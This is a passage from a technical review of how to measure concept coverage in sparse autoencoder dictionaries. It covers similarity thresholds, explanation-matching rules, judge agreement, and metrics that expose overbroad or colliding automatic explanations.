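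$$N_\ell(\tau) = \#\{\,c : \max_{i \in \ell} s(q_c, e_i) > \tau\,\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\tau$ is the threshold and $q_c$ is the vector for concept $c$. The chart therefore shows a coverage count for each layer, although Yan and colleagues built the tool for exploration and do not present the count as a measured coverage rate.

Clicking on a bar shows the latents for that layer. One panel lists the categories, the number of latents in each, and the number they share. Two other panels map the latents by the similarity of their directions in the dictionary. The first map reduces the directions to two dimensions, which can make close latents look far apart. The second groups latents whose directions lie within a set distance of one another, and merges groups that share members. The user can also open a latent's page on Neuronpedia to see the texts on which it fires.

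Yan and colleagues used the maps to look for changes between layers. For THINGSplus, the latents were densely packed in the early layers, separated into two large clusters in the middle, and came together again in later layers. The pattern was weaker for Subjects. They also found, between food and animals, a group containing latents for sugar, honey and bees.

These maps include only latents that passed the threshold, so the patterns depend partly on the explanations. A layer with vaguer explanations would probably have fewer latents on the map and a shorter bar on the chart, even if it represented just as many concepts. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of the latents they find depends heavily on the quality of the automatic explanations.

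### What the threshold does to the count

Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of concepts discovered, but there is little evidence on how fast the number changes. Users of SAE Semantic Explorer can move the threshold and watch the bars change, but Yan and colleagues report counts only at 0.5 and do not explain why they chose that value.

The toy dictionary shows what can go wrong. The similarities in this table are invented.

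| Concept | Most similar explanation | Similarity | Does the latent stand for the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sarcasm | "sarcastic remarks" | 0.74 | yes |
| fox | "mentions of Fox News" | 0.58 | no |
| mortgage | "loans secured on a house" | 0.47 | yes |
| helium | "chemical elements" | 0.41 | no |

The search discovers one concept at a threshold of 0.6, two at 0.5, three at 0.45, and all four at 0.4. No threshold gives the right set, because the wrong latent for "fox" scores higher than the right one for "mortgage". The count at 0.5 is correct, but one of the two concepts counted is wrong.

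A fixed threshold also favours large dictionaries. Whether a concept is counted depends only on its most similar explanation, and a larger dictionary has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose an unrelated explanation has a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold for a given concept, and that these accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accidental pass would then be 15% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 48% for one of 65,536, and nearly 100% for one of a million. Part of any increase in coverage with dictionary size could therefore come from accidental passes in the search.

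The wording and length of the explanations can also affect the scores. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's explainer had to begin every explanation with "This neuron captures...". Leaving these words in when embedding the explanations probably makes them more similar to one another and less similar to a bare concept name. A threshold that works for ten-word labels may be too high for explanations several lines long.

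Jiang and colleagues use a cut-off for the opposite purpose. When they look for surprising pairs of latents, they treat two labels as different in meaning if their similarity is below 0.2. It is uncertain whether the two scales are comparable. If they are, texts with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.5 may be loosely related but do not count as a discovery.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with other measures of latents, such as the similarity of the words that a latent makes the model more likely to write. These measures are continuous and have no apparent cut-off, but setting one makes it possible to count latents and compare layers. This is a reasonable argument for using a threshold, but not for any particular value. A researcher who needs a count should at least report it at several thresholds. If the count barely changes between 0.45 and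 0.55, the choice of 0.5 matters little, although many of the matches could still be wrong.

### Finding the best dictionary for a concept

ConceptViz, a similar tool, covers 26 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one per layer, with 16,384 latents each. It embeds the explanations and the user's query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces vectors of 3,072 numbers. It then ranks all of the latents together, about 426,000, without a similarity threshold.

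The tool then works out which dictionary to recommend. It counts how many of the 10 most similar latents come from each dictionary, and ranks the dictionaries by that number. It does the same for the top 100 and the top 1,000, and averages the three ranks:

$$\mathrm{AvgRank}(D) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_{10}(D) + r_{100}(D) + r_{1000}(D)\right)$$

For example, suppose that only three dictionaries are competing, with these invented counts:

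| Dictionary | Latents in top 10 | In top 100 | In top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 5 | 33 | 280 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| Layer 11 | 3 | 40 | 390 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| Layer 20 | 2 | 27 | 330 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |

The tool would recommend layer 11, although layer 4 has more of the closest matches. Li and colleagues intend the average to balance specific matches against broader ones, which seems sensible for a broad concept like "plant".

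It is less suitable for checking whether a dictionary contains a narrow concept. Few of the 1,000 latents most similar to "helium" will be about helium, so loosely related explanations will largely determine the third rank. A dictionary with one excellent helium latent adds only that latent to each count, and could rank below a dictionary with many latents for gases and balloons. One dictionary always comes first, even if none has the concept. Researchers can use the ranking to choose where to look, but they still have to decide whether any latent there matches the concept.

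### Rewriting the query

ConceptViz also uses GPT-4o to suggest a better query. For "plant", it suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The tool plots the similarity scores of the top 2,000 latents for a query, and the user in this example adopted the suggested query because it produced more high scores.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean better matches. Explanations often begin with phrases such as "words related to" or "references to", so a query in the same style may score higher with all of them, whatever the subject. Rewriting can also change the concept. The new query usefully excludes factories, but it leans towards farming and away from wild plants. Rewriting can help a search find explanations that use different words, but a researcher counting coverage should check that the new query still means the same as the entry on the list.

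For broader goals, Jiang and colleagues use several queries instead of one. If a user wants to group news articles by topic, a language model suggests up to ten phrases, such as "sports" and "politics", and the software keeps the latents closest to each. In one test they kept the top 100 for every phrase. Applied to a single concept, the same approach would produce synonyms to search alongside the original name, making it easy to see which wording found the match.

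### Having a language model read the shortlist

In Jiang and colleagues' toolkit, the embedding search only produces candidates. A language model then reads the query and the candidate latents' numbers and labels, and returns the relevant latents, most relevant first. This step is called reranking, although it also removes candidates. Because the language model reads the query and the label together, it can separate labels that an embedding model would confuse, such as brief responses and requests for brief responses.

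Reranking improved results only slightly in the toolkit's tests, which used the selected latents to find documents with a given property. It may help a coverage count more, because a single wrong latent is enough to make an absent concept count as present. An error like that does less damage when several latents contribute to a result.

The prompt would need to change first. It defines a latent as relevant if it is likely to appear in a text that fits the query, so a latent for balloons and one for the periodic table are both relevant to "helium", even though neither stands for helium. A prompt for counting coverage has to require that the label describe the concept itself, and it has to allow an empty answer.

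After reranking, the toolkit scores each document by a weighted sum of the activations of the selected latents. A temperature setting controls how widely the weight is spread, and at very low values the top latent gets nearly all of it. Jiang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1.5 on six collections of text. The lowest value did poorly on all six, which they attribute to labels that are imprecise and too narrow. The best value on average was 0.2.

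Several latents can work better than one. For example, when the query was for responses that repeat themselves, the top three latents all had labels about a model being stuck in a repetitive loop. Each may fire on somewhat different repetitive texts, so together they probably catch more than any one does. The toolkit scored 0.53 on this query, where 1 means that every matching document ranks above all the others. A search that embedded example phrases and compared them directly with the documents scored 0.13.

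Whether a concept has one latent or five does not matter for finding documents, but it does matter for measuring coverage if the standard is a single latent that fires on the concept and little else. A group of latents can find repetitive text well even if none of them meets that standard. A researcher measuring coverage can therefore use the same shortlist and reranking, but should judge each latent separately.

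## Deciding whether an explanation names the concept

After a search, the researcher has a shortlist of explanations for each concept and must decide which to accept. Few explanations consist of the concept's name alone, so the researcher needs a rule for which other wordings count. Two reasonable rules can give very different coverage for the same dictionary.

### Lenient and strict rules

An explanation may describe the concept itself, something broader, or something narrower. It may also list the concept among several items, or describe something only related to it. The table gives an invented explanation of each kind for the concept "London" and applies two rules.

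The strict rule accepts only explanations that describe the same thing. The lenient rule comes from Meng and colleagues, who had a language model judge whether their new explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. They told it to answer yes if the two explanations were synonymous or overlapped strongly, if either was a subset of the other, or if they had a strong direct association.

| Relation | Explanation | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
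|---|---|---|---|
| Same | "mentions of London" | match | match |
| Broader | "European capital cities" | match | no match |
| Narrower | "London in the Victorian era" | match | no match |
| One item among several | "London, tax forms and rugby" | match | no match |
| Merely related | "red double-decker buses" | match if the association seems strong | no match |

The lenient rule suited its original purpose because two good explanations of one latent often differ in breadth. It can only raise the agreement figure, so a stricter rule would probably have given less than the 52% mentioned earlier. In a coverage count, the lenient rule would let one latent for European capitals match every European capital on the list.

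The strict rule fits the standard that a latent must fire on the concept and on little else, but it can reject a good latent because the explainer added a few stray words.

### One explanation and three concepts

On Neuronpedia, a latent in layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B has the explanation "references to London and its related entities", written by GPT-4o mini. The latent is one of about 131,000 in its dictionary. Suppose the concept list contains London, Camden (a London borough) and England.

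| Concept | Relation to the explanation | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | the same, with an addition | match | match |
| Camden | part of what the explanation describes | match | no match |
| England | contains what the explanation describes | match | no match |

The explanation names three concepts under the lenient rule but only London under the strict one. A very literal judge would reject London too, because "related entities" goes beyond the city itself. On a list of the 32 London boroughs, this explanation alone would give 100% coverage under the lenient rule and 0% under the strict one.

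Camden and England are also awkward because their relation to London is one of part and whole, whereas a spaniel is a kind of dog. *AgentMap* (2026), a paper on matching the entries of two structured vocabularies, instructs its language model to exclude candidates that are only related, part-based or at the same level when it looks for a broader concept. A judge for a coverage count needs a similar instruction, or it may treat a city as a subset of its country.

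The latent fires on about one token in 9,000, which suggests that it responds to something fairly specific. A researcher would have to look at its activations to find out whether it fires on Camden.

### Anthropic's procedure

Templeton and colleagues used a rule between these two when they measured coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet. They followed three steps for each concept:

1. They ran a prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
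2. They took the five latents with the highest activations and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. A human rater read the five explanations and judged whether each specifically indicated the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the latent.

This rule accepts explanations that describe the concept itself or something narrower, and rejects those that describe something broader or merely related. An explanation that lists several things passes only if the concept is the main one. Templeton and colleagues say that an explanation about mid-20th century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one with "especially Richard Feynman" would just barely pass. They add that most cases are much clearer. In a case like this, however, the result depends on which phrase the explainer used, and another explainer could easily choose the other phrase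 for the same latent.

Accepting subsets settles the earlier question about San Francisco, because the largest dictionary then still covers the city through its eleven specialised latents, even if no single one fires on every mention of it. Under the same rule, the London explanation names London but not Camden. Whether it also names England depends on whether a part of a country counts as a subset of it.

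The procedure shortlists latents by their activations, and a rater then judges from the explanations which ones match. Searching the explanations instead finds candidates by their text. Starting from activations allows a latent to reach the shortlist even if its explanation uses unexpected words, and the prompt can specify the intended sense of an ambiguous name, as "the physicist" does for Feynman. It also ensures that every candidate has fired on the concept's name at least once. But the rater sees only the explanation, so the procedure does not check what else the latent fires on.

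An example from another part of the paper shows why the shortlist needs a second step. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents respond, in order, to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

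All five latents fire strongly on the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, but only the latent for the bridge itself clearly passes. The latent for "Golden Gate" phrases is borderline because it might also fire on Golden Gate Park.

### Boroughs and frequencies

The 60% coverage of London boroughs mentioned earlier, roughly 19 of the 32, comes from this procedure. Yet Sonnet could name tens of individual streets in many of the boroughs, so Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model represents many more concepts than the dictionary contains.

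They then examined which concepts get latents. Chemical elements that appear often in the training data almost always had one, and elements that appear rarely or never did not. To measure this, they used their four lists of elements, cities, animals and foods. The frequency at which a concept was as likely as not to have a latent was similar across the categories. It was also closely related to the size of the dictionary:

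$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $f_{50}$ is that frequency, in mentions per token, and $N$ is the number of latents in use, excluding those that never fire. The measured frequencies were consistently slightly below $1/N$. The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million latents in use, so in the smallest, a concept had an even chance of having a latent if it appeared slightly less than once per million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by $N$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped. They infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion latents in use.

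This regularity is some evidence that the match decisions are sound, because careless decisions would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in three dictionaries. The near-complete coverage of common elements also suggests that the procedure rarely misses a latent for a common name. The coverage is weaker evidence against false matches, because common names are also more likely to appear in explanations of latents that do something else.

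The frequencies contain errors. Templeton and colleagues counted a name whenever it appeared with a space on each side, so their count for the element lead includes "lead" as a verb. This doesn't affect whether lead has a latent, but it makes the element look more common than it is. If lead had no latent, it would wrongly appear to be a common concept that the dictionary lacks. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in Sonnet's training data or in the dictionaries' training data, because the two are too similar for the study to separate their effects.

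### What the shortlist and the word list exclude

The rater reads explanations of only five latents, but up to about 300 fire on an average token. Templeton and colleagues say that the most active latents often reflect syntax, punctuation or specific words rather than the concept of interest. In a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents for the Lakers, California and Los Angeles area codes all helped produce the answer, but they ranked only 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation across the prompt. A prompt that names the concept is an easier case, but a relevant latent could still rank sixth or fire on a token before the last one. Some of the boroughs without a match may therefore have a latent.

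Elsewhere, Templeton and colleagues reduce this problem by using several prompts for the same concept. They keep latents that fire on all of them and remove those that also fire on contrasting prompts. This would probably improve a coverage count too, but it takes more work for each concept.

For the frequency study, Templeton and colleagues focused on concepts that a single word expresses unambiguously. This makes frequencies easier to count, but it excludes names such as "golden retriever" and words with several common meanings from the word list. All four categories consist of physical things and places, so the results may not apply to concepts such as deception. A prompt ending in the word "deception" would probably activate latents for discussions of deception, which may not be the latents that activate when someone is lying.

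### Human and language-model judges

Templeton and colleagues describe a single human rater and give no figure for agreement between raters. Human judgement is also slow. A rater judging five explanations for each of the 1,448 concepts in THINGSplus would make 7,240 decisions, which at 15 seconds each would take about 30 hours for one dictionary. A language model is therefore an attractive alternative.

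The percentage of cases on which two judges agree can be misleading. Most explanations on a shortlist fail, so two judges who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two judges each accept 10% of explanations and agree on 90% of them, chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.44. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared people and language models at grading answers, found an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters.

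People seem to agree more on yes-or-no judgments than on finer categories. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged 40 latents and agreed on 92.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.826. When they chose a relation label, agreement fell to 70% and kappa to 0.576. Their task was not concept matching, but raters choosing among five relations could well have similar difficulty.

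A written rubric with examples may help. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) uses a language model to grade image labels. Under its rubric, "warbler" is slightly too broad for a golden-winged warbler, "dog" is much too broad for a samoyed, and "samoyed" is too specific for a dog. A label that lists several options is wrong, even "robin or cardinal" for a bird. This is a sensible starting point for concept matching, where a latent that responds to two different things does not represent either.

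That paper also tests how much the choice of judge matters, using the 2024 model Llama 3 72B as the reference. On two groups of images, Qwen3-30B had kappas of 0.84 and 0.82 with the reference, while a much smaller Llama model had 0.64 and 0.48. Rewording the rubric for the reference model gave kappas from 0.76 to 0.91. Rewording the rubric can therefore change the results about as much as switching to another capable model.

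Lists need their own rule because explainers often write them. When Meng and colleagues filtered explanations for quality, they accepted a list only if its terms described one shared property. "Helium, neon and argon" would pass as a description of noble gases, but "helium, mortgages and foxes" would not. Under the strict rule, a coverage judge would still have to reject the first list for the concept "helium".

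### Are language models too lenient?

In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with people 97.3% of the time when each used explanations to predict where latents fire. This does not guarantee that the model can reliably decide whether an explanation names a concept, which depends more on how strictly the judge applies the rule.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) reports a much less encouraging comparison between a language model's judgments and those of three psychologists. Both judged whether turning each of 723 candidate latents for personality traits, such as extraversion, up and down changed the steered model's writing in the expected way. The psychologists accepted 138 latents after discussion, and the language model accepted 286. Only 103 were on both lists.

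Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the language model found 75% of the latents the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected 64% of the latents it accepted, and it accepted more than twice as many as they did. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.31 between the language model and the psychologists' consensus. Among the psychologists, before they discussed their disagreements, a version of kappa for three raters averaged 0.74. The language model had instructions to be conservative and to reject a latent if unsure, so such instructions are not enough to prevent lenient judgments. The judges read altered outputs rather than explanations, and a newer model might do better, but a coverage count could suffer from the same leniency.

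*Less is Enough* (2026) gives a more favourable result. GPT-4o mini rated latents as relevant to a task with "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and two people checked samples of the latents it had selected. The two agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant and 4% to 6% were irrelevant. The rest were unclear or disputed. Being relevant to a broad task, such as detecting toxic text, is an easier standard to meet than representing one concept. The check also covered only selected latents, so it doesn't measure how many relevant ones the model rejected.

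A reasonable approach is to have a language model label how each shortlisted explanation relates to the concept, and have people check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases. With these labels, the researcher can report coverage under several rules without repeating the labeling, and can later use the error rates from the sample to correct the count. Zhang and colleagues use a similar method, in which a psychologist checks the language model's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three.

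Even a judge that reads explanations perfectly can still pick the wrong latents if the explanations are wrong. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. For 155 of them, they found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the excerpts that activated the latent most strongly. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22.

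### Later versions of the procedure

Later work has changed parts of Anthropic's procedure. SAE Semantic Explorer, the tool with the 0.5 similarity threshold, replaces the activation shortlist with an embedding search and has no judge. *Less is Enough* keeps a judgement about meaning, but a language model makes it, and the people who check the results see the texts that activate the latent.

Zhang and colleagues still choose candidates by activations, but replace the single prompt with 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. In each pair, one sentence describes how a person who scores high on the trait would react to a situation, and the other describes how a person who scores low would react. The candidates are latents that fire much more often on one kind of sentence than on the other. The method therefore suits concepts that no single word expresses.

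The final decision then depends on how the latent affects the model's writing, which can conflict with coverage as defined here. One latent fired on 88.4% of the sentences for one side of conscientiousness and 9.6% of those for the other, but turning it up or down hardly changed the output. Zhang and colleagues consider it largely irrelevant to the output, but it could still be a good match for someone who wants to know which concepts activate the dictionary's latents.

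Klotz and colleagues match latents to concepts without using explanations. They compare where a latent fires with human labels for each image's attributes, and score the match by F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most images with the attribute and few without it. They also test whether the latent responds correctly when two images differ in exactly one attribute. These tests are more direct than reading an explanation, but they require labelled examples for every concept on the list.

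## False matches from vague or overbroad explanations

An explanation can contain a concept's name even when the latent does not represent that concept. The explanation may describe more than the latent responds to, be too vague to rule anything out, or use the name in another sense. In this table, the Tom example comes from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, and the enzyme example is invented.

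| Fault | What the latent fires on | Explanation | Falsely matched to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Tom" directly after "Hello" | "the name Tom" | Tom |
| Too vague | names of enzymes | "important scientific terms" | helium, gravity, fossils and many others |
| Another sense | mentions of Fox News | "mentions of Fox News" | fox |

The explanation "the name Tom" excludes nearly all text and is wrong only about the few texts where Tom appears without "Hello". "Important scientific terms" excludes much less, so it can match dozens of entries if the search uses a similarity threshold or a lenient judge. A strict judge would avoid these false matches, but would also reject the explanation for "enzymes", causing a miss.

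*DECODE* distinguishes two causes of overbroad explanations. The explainer may overlook something that the activating texts share, such as a topic, a tone or a word ending, or the problem may lie in the dictionary itself. In the second case, for example, two latents may divide mathematical terms between them with no recognisable difference between the two groups. "Mathematical terms" is then too broad for both latents, and no short explanation would be accurate for either.

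### The search for "fox"

"Mentions of Fox News" is an accurate explanation, so checking it against the latent's activations would not reveal a problem. The error arises only when a search for the animal "fox" matches this explanation.

Yan and colleagues' search for "fox", mentioned earlier, consistently returned latents related to Fox News across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. In their map of latents with similar directions, the nearest neighbour in the same group was related to "wolf". They give this as an example of related meanings staying close together from layer to layer.

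In a coverage count, the same error would recur in every layer where a Fox News explanation passes the threshold. These repeated matches would add little evidence that the model has a fox latent, because they probably all result from the word "Fox" in the explanations. A researcher might still mistake them for confirmation.

The wolf result makes the case less clear, because there is no obvious reason for a latent for a television channel to lie near one for wolves. Some of the latents may respond to "fox" in both senses, and the explainer's excerpts may have been mostly about the channel. The explanation would then be too narrow, but the match would still be false under the standard used here, because the latent would also fire on the channel.

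### How detection scoring misses overbroad explanations

Researchers usually check the quality of an explanation with detection scoring. A judge reads the explanation and predicts whether the latent fires on each of a set of texts, usually half of which activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Paulo and colleagues note that detection scoring is more forgiving than asking for a prediction on every token, because the explanation only has to identify the right kind of text.

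An explanation can go wrong in two directions, which recall and precision measure separately:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the explanation and activate the latent}}{\text{all texts that activate the latent}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the explanation and activate the latent}}{\text{all texts that fit the explanation}}$$

An overbroad explanation has high recall and low precision. Suppose 10,000 texts in a corpus contain "Tom", 100 of them contain "Hello Tom", and a latent fires only on those 100. The explanation "the name Tom" then has 100% recall but only 1% precision.

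Detection scoring would probably give this explanation a perfect score. The judge reads the 100 activating texts, which all contain "Tom", and 100 random silent texts. Only about one silent text in 1,000 contains "Tom", so there is a 90% chance none of the 100 does. In that case the judge gets all 200 right, as it would with the correct explanation, "Tom after Hello". If one silent text contains "Tom", the score is still 99.5%.

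*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an even harder case, in which "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello". The explainer then has no reason to mention "Hello", and no sample from the corpus could show that the explanation is too broad. The error would appear only when someone ran the latent on other text.

Vague explanations are easier to detect than overbroad ones. A judge given the explanation "important words" has to guess or say yes to nearly everything, and either way scores about 50%. Keeping only high-scoring explanations therefore removes many vague ones but leaves many that are too broad.

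As Zhang and Wang recount, OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* criticised earlier scoring methods for favouring recall, and measured precision and recall separately. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They tested explanations on sentences that don't activate the feature but are similar in meaning to ones that do. These sentences were better than random non-activating ones at proving explanations wrong, and exposed biases in existing methods.

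The Tom example shows why similar negatives help. If 50 of the 100 silent texts contain "Tom", the judge is wrong about all 50, and the score for "the name Tom" falls to 75%, while the score for "Tom after Hello" stays at 100%.

### How common the problem is

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, includes an informal check in which language models turned the explanations of some latents into regular expressions, which are patterns that a computer can search for exactly. The researchers measured how well each pattern predicted where the latent fired, using F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high. About half of the explanations scored at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

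These latents may not be typical, because many of the paper's most predictive ones respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. An explanation like "the word 'thorough'" is easier to turn into a pattern than one like "deception". More abstract explanations could well be less precise. Some of the errors may also come from the patterns rather than the explanations.

*SAEExplainer* measures this more broadly by having a language model write texts to fit an explanation, then checking whether they activate the latent. Across six layers of three models, Neuronpedia's default explanations scored from 16% to 38%. Explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in every layer, from 19% to 56%. An explanation with a low score may be too broad, but it could also be incomplete or wrong. Any of these faults can cause false matches, and many researchers search the default explanations.

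### Which scores fall when an explanation is too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. They begin with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall because all three pets are animals, so recall cannot distinguish it from "pet". Its precision is only 50%. Precision has the opposite weakness, because "dog" gets a perfect score even though the neuron also fires on cats.

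Their two sanity checks apply this idea to units whose correct concept is known. The Missing Labels Test removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates an overly narrow explanation. The Extra Labels Test adds the label to random inputs that lack it until twice as many inputs have it, which imitates an overly broad explanation. A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often some of the scores fell noticeably, averaged over image and language models.

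| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on activating inputs and accuracy on non-activating inputs. Detection scoring with equal numbers of each estimates the same quantity, so it should have the same weakness as balanced accuracy, although Oikarinen and colleagues did not test it under that name.

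The failures mostly involve units that rarely fire. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of texts, and its explanation fits all of those and an equal number of others. Its balanced accuracy is then

$$1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

Suppose an explanation matches every text on which a latent fires, plus an equal number on which it doesn't. If the latent fires on a tenth of all texts, the explanation's balanced accuracy is 0.944, so the error is visible. If the latent fires on one text in 10,000, balanced accuracy is 0.99995. F1 is 0.67 in both cases. Training pushes SAE latents to fire rarely, so balanced accuracy is especially likely to hide overbroad explanations of them.

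Switching to F1 is not enough if the sample stays the same. With 100 activating texts and 100 random silent ones, "the name Tom" would usually get a perfect F1 too. The correlation rows in the table show the same effect. Correlation passes on all inputs but fails when the strongest activations make up half of the sample. The sample needs to either keep activating and silent texts in their natural proportions or include enough silent texts that fit the explanation.

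Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that tests using newly generated inputs favour explanations that are too narrow. *SAEExplainer*, which trains its explainer on such a test, may have this problem. Its explanation for the latent that responds to the programming language Dart names a library, a file, a class and two concepts. Those details help a language model write text that activates the latent. But a search for "async" would also find this explanation, although "async" is only one of the details.

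### Clarity, Responsiveness and Purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores because each detects different faults. Three measure how well an explanation fits the texts on which a latent fires. The fourth, Faithfulness, measures the latent's effect on the model's output, which matters less here.

Clarity measures whether someone could use the explanation to write texts that activate the latent. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the researcher compares the latent's activations on them, $A_c$, with its activations on random natural texts, $A_n$:

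$$G(A_c, A_n) = \left|\, 2 \cdot \frac{\#\{(a_c, a_n) : a_c > a_n\}}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1 \,\right|$$

The fraction is the AUROC, which the formula rescales so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. As written, the formula counts ties as 0, so a latent that never activated on any text would score 1. For sparse latents, a tie should count as half.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. The researcher selects texts from different levels of activation, and a language model rates each one 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. The researcher discards texts rated 1 as ambiguous. Those rated 2 form $A_c$, and those rated 0 form $A_n$.

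Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether strong activations occur only on the concept. It is the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Here $r_j$ and $p_j$ are the recall and precision at the $j$-th activation cut-off, with cut-offs ordered from high to low. This formula uses the latent's activation to predict the concept, so precision is the share of texts above the cut-off that express the concept. Purity is low for a latent that responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words.

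One of the paper's examples is a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "she has three novels under her belt". Its explanation is just "belt". Clarity is low, but Responsiveness and Purity are high.

A small invented sample shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model writes four texts about belts: a leather belt, a seat belt, the asteroid belt, and having experience under one's belt. Only the last activates the latent. Compared with random texts that don't activate the latent, one of the four has a higher activation and the other three tie, so the AUROC is 0.625 and Clarity is 0.25. Now suppose there are eight natural texts, four that use "under one's belt" and four that don't mention belts. The latent activates only on the first four, so Responsiveness and Purity are both 1. If one of the texts that don't activate the latent were about seat belts, Responsiveness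 would fall only to 0.8 and Purity to 0.925.

The explanation "belt" can cause two errors in a coverage count. If the list contains "belt" as an item of clothing, the search will probably return this latent, which is a false match. If the list also contains the expression, worded as "having experience of something", the search will probably miss the latent, because the explanation doesn't mention experience. If the dictionary has no latent for the item of clothing, the two errors cancel out, as they did in the toy dictionary.

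An overbroad explanation can instead have low Responsiveness and Purity, as in another of Puri and colleagues' examples. A likely reason is that the explanation fits a lot of ordinary text, so the natural sample includes many texts that fit it but don't activate the latent. Texts about belts, by contrast, are rare, and a small sample may include only those that activate the latent.

Puri and colleagues also scored Neuronpedia's explanations for 1,000 random latents from each of two dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

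| Dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 16,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| about 65,000 latents | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

All three scores are lower for the larger dictionary, especially Clarity. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes each latent harder to describe precisely. They also found a group of latents with the same pattern as the belt latent. SAE Semantic Explorer uses Neuronpedia explanations for dictionaries of the larger size, so some of the concepts it discovers are probably such false matches. If these matches become more common as dictionaries grow, they would add to the advantage that a fixed threshold already gives large dictionaries.

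### Many latents with one explanation

Broad explanations are also more likely to fit several latents. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision and measures it in 722 latents that human experts had annotated for an earlier project. There were only 235 different annotations, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common annotation, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

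McCann measures how much an annotation reveals about which latent it belongs to. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or that many yes-or-no questions if each one halves the possibilities. If $n_a$ latents share annotation $a$, someone who knows the annotation still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to identify the latent. On average, the annotation therefore supplies

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

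For example, suppose four of eight latents share the annotation "plural nouns", two share "he", and the other two each have their own. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. Knowing its annotation leaves 2 bits of uncertainty for half of the latents, 1 bit for a quarter and none for the rest, which averages 1.25 bits. The annotations therefore supply 1.75 bits. For the 722 latents, identifying one takes 9.50 bits, and the annotations supply 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are about as much uncertainty as choosing between seven equally likely latents.

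Detection scoring does not reveal when one explanation fits many latents, because it tests each latent separately. If "plural nouns" correctly predicts when each of 101 latents fires, it can get a high score for all of them.

McCann's proposed discrimination score compares each latent with its closest rivals. For a latent $f$, the researcher finds the $k$ other latents that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each rival $g$, the researcher then collects texts $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires and texts $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires. The judge $J$ reads the explanation of $f$, written $e_f$, and estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

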